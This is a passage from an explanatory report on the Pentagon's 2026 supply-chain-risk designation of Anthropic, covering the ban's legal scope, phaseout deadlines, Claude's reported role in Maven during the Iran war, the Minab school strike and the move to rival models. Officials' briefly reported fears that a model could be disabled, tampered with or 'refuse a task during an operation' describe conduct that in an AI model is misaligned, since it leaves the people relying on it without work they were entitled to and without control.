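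The company also argued that there was no emergency. The Pentagon had known about and accepted Anthropic's usage limits for more than a year, and Hegseth was keeping Claude in military use for up to six more months while his staff continued to negotiate. This is a strong argument against the claim that the threat could not wait 30 days. An official could answer that removing a product takes time even when the danger is urgent, but that explains the phaseout better than it explains why the Pentagon could not hear from Anthropic during it.

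Hegseth took every action that section 4713 permits, for all of Anthropic's products. This in effect barred the company from existing and future Pentagon contracts, including as a subcontractor. As of July, the designation still covered only Pentagon contracts, though a designation by one agency could prompt a council of agencies set up under FASCSA to start a process that leads to a government-wide exclusion.

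The Pentagon enforces both statutes through clauses in its contracts, as Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) explains, and neither applies directly to a contractor's business. The FASCSA clauses generally require a contractor to look for the named product in work done under the contract, report any it finds within three business days, and plan how to deal with it. A company whose contract lacks the relevant clause may therefore have fewer obligations than an official's letter suggests.

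Anthropic also had to file two lawsuits, because each designation had to be challenged in a different court. When Judge Lin suspended the section 3252 designation on 26 March, Michael responded within hours that the designation was "in full force and effect", Breaking Defense reported. That was true of the FASCSA designation, which was still in force in July.

### How much of a contractor's work the ban covered

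Amodei gave the designation a much narrower reading than Hegseth's post had. He said on 5 March that it applied only where customers used Claude as a "direct part of" their military contracts. On this reading, a company could hold Pentagon contracts and still use Claude in the rest of its business. Microsoft's lawyers studied the designation and reached a similar view, and Microsoft said it could "continue to work with Anthropic on non-defense related projects".

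Amodei and Microsoft had commercial reasons to prefer a narrow reading, but the government's lawyers soon confirmed most of it. In the California case they told Judge Lin that contractors could use Claude in commercial work and in work for other federal agencies. They also said section 3252 did not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system, because the designation applied only if Anthropic was formally a subcontractor on that project. The Pentagon might still forbid such use, but it would need some other authority.

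The government described the FASCSA designation more strictly. In a 19 March filing quoted in Anthropic's brief, it told the appeals court that contractors could not use the company's products "while working on Department contracts".

Suppose a software company writes code for a missile-defense system and also runs a payroll service for shops. Under Hegseth's post, it would have had to stop all business with Anthropic. Under the FASCSA designation, it could use Claude for the payroll service but not for the missile-defense contract. Under section 3252, as the government's lawyers described it, the company could use Claude even to write the missile-defense code. Amodei's phrase fits the FASCSA version best, although it leaves unclear whether a programmer could use Claude to summarize emails about the contract.

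Contractors may not have received this precise account from the Pentagon. In April the defense company General Atomics told suppliers in its *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026) that the restriction covered all contracts in the defense industrial base, without separating national security systems from other work. Mayer Brown found that some requests to contractors went beyond what their contracts required. So the ban was probably wider in practice than in law, even after the government disowned Hegseth's broadest statements.

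### A label meant for foreign adversaries

No American company had received such a designation before, and critics objected that the law was meant for other targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat on the armed services and intelligence committees, called it "a dangerous misuse of a tool meant to address adversary-controlled technology". Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, also objected, calling it "massive overreach".

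A group of former officials and policy experts, including the former CIA director Michael Hayden, wrote to lawmakers that these powers exist to protect the country "from companies beholden to Beijing or Moscow". They called applying the label to Anthropic a "category error". According to Anthropic, the government had never publicly used section 4713 before. The government's only known use of the wider act was against a Swiss company with Russian backing.

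The history supports the critics, but the wording is less decisive. The definition in section 3252 refers to "an adversary" without saying the adversary must be foreign. In its 2012 instructions for the law, the Pentagon described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". "Other hostile elements" could include an American company if there were reason to think it would sabotage a system. So the objection that Anthropic is American does not settle the matter, and the better question is whether the company had done anything that resembled preparing sabotage.

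The Pentagon responded publicly by repeating its position on all lawful purposes, saying it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by limiting what the military could lawfully do with an important tool. Amodei replied that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. The Pentagon's statement is a reasonable explanation for choosing another supplier, but it does not show that Anthropic might secretly damage a military system, the danger both statutes describe.

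Michael tried to make that connection in his memorandum. He argued that an AI model is hard to inspect and easy to manipulate, and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. In his account, the risk grew first when Anthropic insisted on limits stricter than the law, then when it claimed a role in approving operations, then when it became hostile in the press, and finally when its leaders questioned a use of Claude during active operations. He said this turned "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" into an unacceptable threat.

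Most of these stages concern what Anthropic said in negotiations or in public. They might explain why Michael no longer trusted the company, but Anthropic had announced its limits in advance rather than hiding them. Anthropic argued that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms quietly and done the damage later. The memorandum's claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation fits the definition best, but the government later abandoned that claim in court. It relied instead on the possibility that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it.

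This is possible, and Anthropic's openness in the negotiations does not rule it out. But the same is true of many suppliers that update their own software, and the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court handling the FASCSA case, declined in April to suspend the designation and described the "impetus" for it as Anthropic's refusal to authorize the uses covered by the company's two exceptions.

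### When the six months ended

Hegseth set his six-month limit, which ran from 27 February to 27 August, in a social media post, but the working deadline was 2 September. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, set it in a memo she signed on 6 March, which gave senior leaders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems and networks. They received the memo the following Monday, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Judge Lin dates the memo 5 March, which would make the deadline 1 September, but CBS News, Reuters and Anthropic's brief all give 6 March.

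Davies then issued a second memo, dated 2 April, that started a new 180-day period. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) revealed the memo in July, and an official website for reporting compliance confirmed the new date.

| Starting point | Period | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Six months | 27 August |
| Formal designation, 3 March | 180 days | 30 August |
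| Davies's first memo, 6 March | 180 days | 2 September |
| Davies's second memo, 2 April | 180 days | 29 September |

30 August is only a calculated date, since Davies counted from her memos and not from the designation. Whether the Pentagon was late depends on which of the other dates is used. Its statement of 5 October came 39 days after Hegseth's deadline but only six days after the one in the April memo. If Claude was still running in Maven in late September, as the reports citing BBC sources said, the Pentagon had missed Hegseth's deadline but not necessarily the one its staff were working to.

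The two memos are almost identical apart from their dates, and differ mainly in that Davies no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk" in April. Breaking Defense gives no reason for the change, but 2 April was also the day Judge Lin's order against the section 3252 designation took effect. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) left the Pentagon free to move to other AI suppliers by lawful means. Dropping the phrase probably helped Davies present the removal as an ordinary change of supplier.

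The March memo gave contracting officers 30 days to notify contractors, who had to certify by the end of the 180 days that their work on Pentagon contracts fully complied. The Air Force Research Laboratory later told its contractors to finish by 1 September, four weeks before the Pentagon's revised date, to leave time for paperwork.

Davies would also grant exemptions from the deadline "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", Alper (2026) reported in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*. The activity had to be critical to a mission, directly support national security operations and have "no viable alternative". A unit that wanted an exemption had to submit a plan for reducing the risk, and only Davies could approve it. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Reuters that he expected "a flurry of waiver requests", because most vendors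 would find it very hard to certify that their supply chains contained nothing from Anthropic.

Davies told officials to remove Claude first from systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defense. This priority was in tension with the exemption, because the users of those systems also had the best chance of qualifying to keep Claude.

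## Claude's reported use in the Iran war during the phaseout

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. US Central Command used Maven, which still included Claude, to help run the American campaign. Although the Pentagon called Claude a security risk, this use did not violate the ban, because Trump and Hegseth had both provided for a six-month phaseout.

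On the evening of the ban, Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* promised a smooth transition "for our troops, and for American military operations". On 5 March, Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that his first priority was that troops not lose important tools "in the middle of major combat operations". He offered the models at nominal cost, with support from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition took and the government permitted. The offer also helped Anthropic's legal case, since a company looks less like a saboteur if it keeps supplying the customer that blacklisted it.

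Michael thought the fighting made Anthropic more dangerous. On 2 March, the third day of the war, he warned that the company might disable Claude during an operation, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In April, the D.C. Circuit also cited the war when it declined to suspend the FASCSA designation.

A military can sensibly keep using a tool from a supplier it distrusts if losing the tool at once would be worse, but that reasoning fits a worry about dependence better than a worry about sabotage. If Michael believed that Anthropic could interfere with a running model, leaving Claude in place at a command that was fighting a war was reckless. Continued use is more consistent with the government's later theory that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivery, because the Pentagon had received and tested the installed versions before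 the ban.

### Evidence about Claude and evidence about Maven

The public evidence about Claude's use in Iran comes mostly from unnamed people. In early March, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the Pentagon was relying on Anthropic's technology to support operations there. Claude was "likely" analysing intelligence and helping to plan operations, according to Reuters' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The source confirmed that the military was using Claude but apparently did not confirm what for.

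The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but "does not directly create targets". Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026) similarly reported in June that Maven used Claude and other AI tools to help generate points of interest and speed up decisions. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) went further, saying that the system used Claude and other tools to generate targets, rank them and match weapons to them. It cited no source for this, so the more cautious description seems safer.

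A point of interest is a place for an officer to examine, and it need not become a target. This distinction matters less when time is short, because an officer who can treat the software's suggestion as a lead when given an afternoon may do little more than accept it when given a minute.

The evidence about Maven is much stronger. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a Newsweek analysis, reported that US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Central Command put the total at 13,000 by 6 April, an average of about 340 a day, or roughly a third of the first day's number. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, said that Maven had supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. The Pentagon also gave Maven long-term status in March by making it a "program of record", even as officials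 planned to remove Claude, one of its models.

None of these figures measures Claude's contribution. To "support" a strike could mean proposing the target or just displaying it on a map, and Maven could do much of this before it included Claude. But people soon began to credit Claude with everything Maven did. On 5 March, George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) told journalists that Claude had helped the military strike 1,000 targets in a day, though it also noted that the Pentagon had not explained how it was using the model. The public evidence supports only the claim that Claude was one component of a platform that helped with those strikes, and nobody has published how many targets Claude was involved with.

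It is also unclear how much the speed helped. The war was still going on in late November, although Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told the White House by July that the target list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reported that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school.

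Sources disagree about how many people died in the Minab school strike. O'Connor reports 156 civilian deaths, including 120 children, which is close to the count that The Next Web attributes to Amnesty International. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Torpey reports that at least 123 children died. Iranian figures are higher. Officials first reported at least 175 dead, and state media later reported that 168 children and 14 teachers had died, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

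In the first account of the cause, people briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates for the strike from Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the school building as a military target. The building had once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, but a fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016. Investigators had considered whether AI models were to blame, but officials said that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably resulted from a common human error.

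By September, officials were attributing a larger role to Maven. Torpey's article relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and too much trust in Maven. Staff had entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected the software to flag stale records or contradictions, though it is unclear why.

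The military had other chances to catch the mistake. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and none of the Pentagon's remaining teams reviewed the site before the launch.

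According to The New Arab, CNN's sources blamed people more directly, saying the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence but staff repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". This is hard to reconcile with the account that users trusted Maven to warn them. Both could be true if the warnings were in a different system, or were general reminders that did not mention this site.

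The March and September accounts also conflict less than they seem to, because trusting software to do a check it does not do is a human error. The software's design and the pressure to move fast can encourage that error.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. Such a check was evidently possible, but that does not mean Palantir had promised the Pentagon one before the war.

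None of these reports traces the recommendation to Claude. Maven could have ranked the site from an old database entry without using a language model, or Claude could have summarized the material that made the site look like a base. The published evidence does not show which happened.

### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon's own review is the most likely place to find an answer. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school. Trump at first blamed Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that when reporters asked in March whether AI had a role, Hegseth's office referred them to Central Command, which declined to comment. More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth a similar question that month and have received no public answer.

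The Senate Armed Services Committee then approved a defense bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he released the findings, according to Amnesty International USA. Lawmakers demanded the findings again in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that the review had been nearly complete for months but that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon had still not released it as of 26 November.

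In September, the United Nations mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, because it had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The Pentagon declined to comment on the finding.

### Amodei's statements in June

Bloomberg asked Amodei about the strike in an interview published on 10 June. He called it "a really terrible thing to happen" and said Anthropic did not know what role Claude or any other AI had played. But he said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies. The company's principle was that "a human makes the final decision", and he thought the military had followed it.

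The Next Web objected that Amodei could not know whether the military had obeyed the principle if he did not know how it had used the model. This is only partly right, because by June the press had reported that officers at Central Command created the coordinates. He could reasonably infer from this that people had chosen the target, whatever Claude did. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he too believed a human had made the final decision. But an inference from news reports is much weaker than the assurance a supplier ordinarily gives about its own product.

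A more serious problem is that Anthropic's exception does not cover a strike that an officer approves after a brief look, because such a strike is not fully autonomous. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, warned that faster targeting could reduce human approval to a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, supports military AI but had a similar concern about adding Claude to Maven. "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" he said at a workshop that month.

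Amodei said that Minab illustrated why a human decision is so important, but it seems to show at least as clearly that a human decision is not enough. In February he had objected to fully autonomous weapons partly because they lack the judgment of trained soldiers. At Minab trained people were making the decisions, and by most accounts they passed on a record that was years out of date. This suggests that a useful limit would have to keep people making the decisions and also cover how much time and information the person approving a strike has.

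Amodei did not want Anthropic to write such a limit. When Bloomberg asked whether he was comfortable with Claude helping the military hit more targets and kill people faster, he said that a stronger United States deters wars and that policy belongs "in the hands of the military decision makers".

### Why Anthropic could not see what Claude did

When an ordinary customer uses Claude, Anthropic's safeguards can examine requests as they arrive and sometimes block them. On a classified network, Anthropic's role ends when it delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor such as Palantir. The model then runs on computers that Anthropic does not control.

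Claude does not need to contact Anthropic to answer a question. It is essentially a very large file of numbers fixed by training, and the prompts and answers stay on the network. Anthropic cannot read them or alter the file from outside. To change how Claude behaves there, Anthropic would have to train a new model and have the Pentagon accept it as a replacement. Anthropic explained this in a 96-page filing with the D.C. Circuit in April, Newsday reported. The company could not see how the model was used and had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

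Anthropic might not have learned much about Minab even from a full record of the prompts. Suppose an analyst asks Claude to summarize ten reports about a naval base. The request looks the same whether the summary goes into a routine briefing or a strike plan. To find out whether Claude contributed to a strike, someone would have to trace the prompt and answer to the target file and then to the officer's decision, and most of those steps happen outside the language model.

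Anthropic could have asked the Pentagon or Palantir how the military was using Claude, but it had good reason to be careful. Michael had already used the company's reported question about the Maduro raid to help justify the designation, and more questions could easily have made Anthropic look as if it wanted a say in operations.

Anthropic could not see how the military was using Claude. In court, that was its best answer to the charge that it could sabotage Claude in wartime, but it also makes one of the company's reassurances hard to interpret. Anthropic said on 27 February that, to the best of its knowledge, the two exceptions had "not affected a single government mission". Someone would probably have complained to Anthropic if the exceptions had got in the military's way, but the company might never have found out if the military had ignored them.

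## Replacing Claude in military systems, March to September 2026

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American in March that "it's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones." But Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in the Iran war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Both statements can be true, because an administrator can redirect requests from one approved model to another in minutes, but people had spent more than a year building things around Claude.

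The Pentagon has not published a full account of the migration, but its orders, and what officials and contractors told reporters, give a fair idea of the work. For example, a hypothetical analyst watches a foreign naval port for a regional command and receives about 300 reports overnight. She has set up a workflow in Maven that passes each report to Claude, which puts the ships, times and places into a table. A short program compares the table with the previous day's and flags ships that have moved. Claude then drafts a page for the morning briefing, which she checks.

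### Finding every use of Claude

Removing a model requires knowing where it is used. Offices that use Claude directly are easy to find, but programs that send text to Claude in the background and display the answer under their own brand are harder to identify. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that contractors supply the government with some products that contain Claude and others that they made with Anthropic's technology "to various degrees".

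It is unclear whether the removal orders covered finished software written with Claude. Pentagon staff widely used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, according to Air Force Times (2026). Programs written with Claude Code can still run after the tool is removed, and they usually look like any other program.

Maven used Claude, and Palantir had built a number of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude Code, according to The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). One source said Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of the software, but nobody would say how long that would take.

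An inventory of the analyst's office has to cover her saved instructions for making the table, her instructions for drafting the page, the connection between Maven and the model, and the comparison program a colleague wrote with Claude Code. A search of her computer for an application called Claude would find none of these.

### Getting a replacement approved and installed

The new model needs approval for the network it will run on. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, had allowed 180 days for the whole removal. Saunders's figure is one contractor's estimate, and another contractor spoke only of months. Replacing the model inside an approved platform is also a smaller change than replacing the platform. Still, the Pentagon probably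 could not have met its deadline at its normal pace.

Stanley said engineers had begun work on several models for "government-owned environments" and expected to have them ready for operations "very soon", according to eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute*.

The analyst may have had Google's Gemini on her unclassified computer since December, but she cannot use it for the port. Her reports are Secret, and Gemini is approved there only for information up to the controlled unclassified level. She has to wait for a model on the Secret network, where administrators must also set its permissions so that it does not show her reports she is not cleared to read.

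### Rewriting prompts and connections

A prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another. In the Pentagon's early tests, models answered the same prompts differently, and rewording the prompts for each model improved the results, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026).

Suppose the analyst sends her old instructions to the new model. The model finds the right ships but puts a polite sentence above the table, and the comparison program stops working. This is annoying but harmless, since she notices at once. A different date format would be worse, because the program might read 3 April as 4 March and continue without warning.

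Replacing Claude would mean a larger loss for people who had built more with it. Some developers would have to give up agents they had created to sift through very large amounts of data. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. Each new workflow presumably meant more for someone to rebuild later.

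### Testing the answers and retraining the users

The best time to test a replacement is while the old model is still available. The analyst could give both models 200 old reports she has already checked and count the ships each one misses or wrongly adds. But two models with the same error rate can make quite different errors.

Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown researcher who studies automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, expects a "slightly heightened risk" of it early in the transition. People who have used Claude for months know which of its answers to double-check, and they will keep looking for the same mistakes even though the replacement makes different ones.

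In the illustration, Claude sometimes confused two ships with similar names, so the analyst learned to check names. The new model gets the names right, but it sometimes reports a planned departure as one that has already happened. The analyst checks the names, finds no mistakes, and trusts the page more than she should. The morning briefing then lists a ship as at sea when it is still in port.

Kahn's warning is plausible, though no published report traces an actual error to the change of models. Some Maven users had reportedly expected the software to catch out-of-date records before the Minab school strike, but it did not. The risk is probably greatest for power users, who had the most customized workflows and knew Claude's weaknesses best, because that knowledge may not apply to a different model.

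Training helps with part of this. When the Pentagon added models to GenAI.mil in August, it offered staff free live and on-demand courses for each one, according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. A general course can teach the analyst how to use the interface and phrase a request, but she will learn about the departure times only by comparing the new model's tables with the reports.

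### Cutting off access

Administrators finish by closing accounts, removing connections, deleting the model and searching the logs for programs that still call it. If they do this too early, people go back to older methods. An official told Reuters that by 19 March staff were already using Microsoft Excel to do by hand some tasks they had used Claude for, such as searching large datasets. The official said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this", but thought the change was wasteful.

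If administrators keep Claude available as a backup, no user is left without a tool, but Claude has not been removed. Michael said that removal took time because Anthropic's technology was part of complex systems, according to Harici's *Pentagon to fully purge Anthropic AI from systems by end of September*.

Only the Pentagon and its contractors can check that Claude is really gone from classified networks, because Anthropic cannot see into them.

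The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, could still use Anthropic's products despite the ban, while the Pentagon was removing Claude from some systems as a security risk. The agency relied on Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, to help find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems, and senior officials there argued that this work would be far harder without it. The agency was also testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks.

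### xAI and OpenAI, February and March

The Pentagon had started looking for other suppliers before the ban. On 23 February, a defense official confirmed xAI's agreement for classified work, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Officials admitted at the time that replacing Claude would be very difficult.

A source told Axios the same day that OpenAI was "not close to getting a deal". OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon four days later, within hours of the ban on Anthropic. O'Brien and Toropin reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he should not have rushed an agreement that "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer, resigned from OpenAI over the agreement.

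OpenAI set out the terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit looks much like the one the Pentagon had offered Anthropic, because it depends on a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the rules as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen it. The published wording only partly supports this, because the testing requirement cites the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons by date, but the clause on human control mentions no date.

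OpenAI relied more on how it would deliver its models. It would run them only in the cloud, use safety software that it controlled and could update, and involve its own security-cleared engineers. OpenAI argued that a cloud service could not power a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon would need a model on board. This is a good argument for a drone that has to keep working after it loses its radio link, but a weaker one for a weapon that stays connected and receives its targets from a model somewhere else.

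The arrangement with OpenAI is also surprising given what the Pentagon had said about Anthropic. Michael had warned that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation, although Anthropic had no access to Claude on classified networks. OpenAI said it would keep running and updating part of its system after delivery. If the Pentagon's main fear was a supplier's technical access, it should have liked OpenAI's arrangement less than Anthropic's.

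On 2 March, after public and internal criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language barring the "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially. Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon had ended three days earlier, reportedly over purchased data, so the Pentagon had accepted a limit with OpenAI close to one it had refused Anthropic.

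The two limits differ slightly because the new language covers only intentional surveillance. An agency searching a purchased file for a foreign spy could say it was not deliberately monitoring the Americans in it. OpenAI also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement. Those agencies had the most obvious use for the data. These gaps probably made the language easier for the Pentagon to accept, but the Pentagon was still willing to put some limits on surveillance in a supplier's contract.

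### Google and the May agreements

In late April, Google agreed to allow classified use of Gemini for "any lawful government purpose", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The Information reported that Google would adjust its safety settings when the government asked, while OpenAI had kept full discretion over its own. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) therefore described Google's contract as the more permissive one. Michael had said in March that he wanted to give every company "all the same exact terms", as Ma reported, but he does not seem to have done so.

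On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The companies were SpaceX (which had merged with xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Pentagon called all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", but several mainly provide chips or cloud computing, so it had fewer than eight alternatives to Claude. It said the aim was to prevent "AI vendor lock", in which a customer cannot easily leave its supplier.

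Smaller companies benefited too. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported in April that generals, combatant commanders and wealthy investors were suddenly calling small defense AI startups.

The military could sign an agreement for a model without yet using it. Three weeks after the May announcement, Bloomberg still described the military as relying heavily on Claude in Maven for its operations against Iran.

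### Tests with 25 users

A senior official, who asked for anonymity, also told Bloomberg that month that the Pentagon had begun testing the candidates at the start of March, three days after Hegseth's announcement. The tests involved 25 heavy users of the Pentagon's AI tools from five regional commands. The candidates included models from OpenAI and Google and ran on a platform separate from Maven. The Pentagon wanted to know which models best supported military operations, and the official thought different models might suit different tasks.

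Some users had expected to prefer Anthropic, but the official said they had resisted the other models less than the Pentagon feared. The official would not release measurements or rankings, but the Pentagon said it might publish a final evaluation.

It is hard to learn much from these tests. Twenty-five experienced users can judge whether a model is pleasant to work with and suggest where it goes wrong, but they cannot reliably measure the rate of rare, serious errors unless each of them checks a great many answers. People also tend to like fluent answers, which can be false. Because the tests ran outside Maven, they could not show whether a model would work with the connections and workflows that made Claude hard to remove.

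### Grok and ChatGPT on GenAI.mil

Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that 1.7 million of the Pentagon's roughly 3 million personnel were using the platform by then, up from 1.3 million at the start of May.

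The new tools were for unclassified office work. ChatGPT Mil, the Pentagon's version, offers chat, file handling and projects, and staff can set it up for repeated tasks such as filling in travel forms. The Pentagon suggested Grok for market research and supply management. Neither tool could take over Claude's classified work in that role. Replacing Claude in Maven was a separate job, although people who read in September that the Pentagon had "added ChatGPT" could easily have confused the two.

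The launch suggests how long approval and installation can take. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for the platform on 9 February (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). It arrived 203 days later, on an unclassified platform that already existed, which was longer than the 180 days Davies had given the whole Pentagon to remove Claude from every network. The reason for the delay is not public, and some of it may have had nothing to do with security reviews.

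ChatGPT was also slightly out of date when it arrived. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told DefenseScoop that staff were getting version 5.4 and would "soon" get version 5.6.

### What users thought of the new models

Opinions on replacing Claude differed, and nobody has published measurements that could settle the matter. In March an IT contractor told Reuters that Claude "is the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The contractor said career IT staff hated the change because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". Others who worked with the military also considered Claude better than the alternatives. A senior official acknowledged that developers were frustrated at losing Claude Code but said they should not depend on a single tool.

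Michael gave the opposite verdict at a conference in September. According to Vincent, he said that military users of Maven who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT "liked it a lot better than Anthropic", and found Grok "way faster" than either. Neither side was neutral, since Michael was defending his own policy and the contractors in March were complaining about extra work. Both may also have been right when they spoke, because models improved quickly between March and September and Michael was talking about new versions of ChatGPT. The Pentagon was removing Claude during those months, so users were presumably comparing the new models with an old version of Claude. This makes the comparison a poor guide to which company had the better model in September, though that hardly matters to a soldier choosing a tool.

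A fast model suits the analyst's 300 reports only if its tables are right. If Grok was as inconsistent as the contractor said, the analyst might have to run each report twice and compare the results.

Two officials who used GenAI.mil gave Vincent their opinions anonymously. One used it for everything possible and refused to look at work that staff had not put through AI at least once. The other paid privately for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes there what took four hours on government systems. That official blamed the platform for the difference, so Claude would presumably have been slow on it too. GenAI.mil had no API, the connection that lets other software use a model, and the official could not build agents or use the tool inside an email inbox.

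The complaint about agents is odd, because the Pentagon had said in May that staff had already deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" on GenAI.mil. The official may have lacked access to a feature that others had, but more likely the official and the Pentagon meant different things by "agent". The Pentagon may count any saved set of instructions, while the official probably wanted an agent that could work across other programs without help.

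### Michael's case against relying on one model

Michael thinks it was a mistake to rely on one model, so the Pentagon would have needed to do much of this even if it had never quarreled with Anthropic. In March he said he needed "redundancy" in case the software failed or refused a task during an operation. In September he said the leading company changes every month or even every week.

He is right about the Pentagon's dependence on Claude. Staff went back to Excel within three weeks of the ban, and the Pentagon could have avoided much of that trouble if a second model had already been running on its classified networks. In May he told Bloomberg that he expected Anthropic's rivals to match its best model with new releases every month or two. If so, the Pentagon had little reason to depend on any one company.

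But contracts with several companies provide redundancy only if people can switch between models. The analyst would need a tested set of instructions for each model and would have to retest them whenever a model changed. Otherwise she will build everything around one model and be in the same position a year later. The Pentagon also has to approve new versions quickly, or its staff will have only old models to choose from. Michael's argument also does not explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, since a customer who wants as many suppliers as possible would ordinarily keep the one it has.

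### What contractors did

Many defense contractors dropped Claude before finding out exactly what the law required. McNamee reports in *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* that in the first week of March, ten companies backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had stopped using Claude for defense work and were replacing it. Alexander Harstrick, the firm's managing partner, said most of its companies had large defense contracts and so were "very strict in their interpretation of the requirements".

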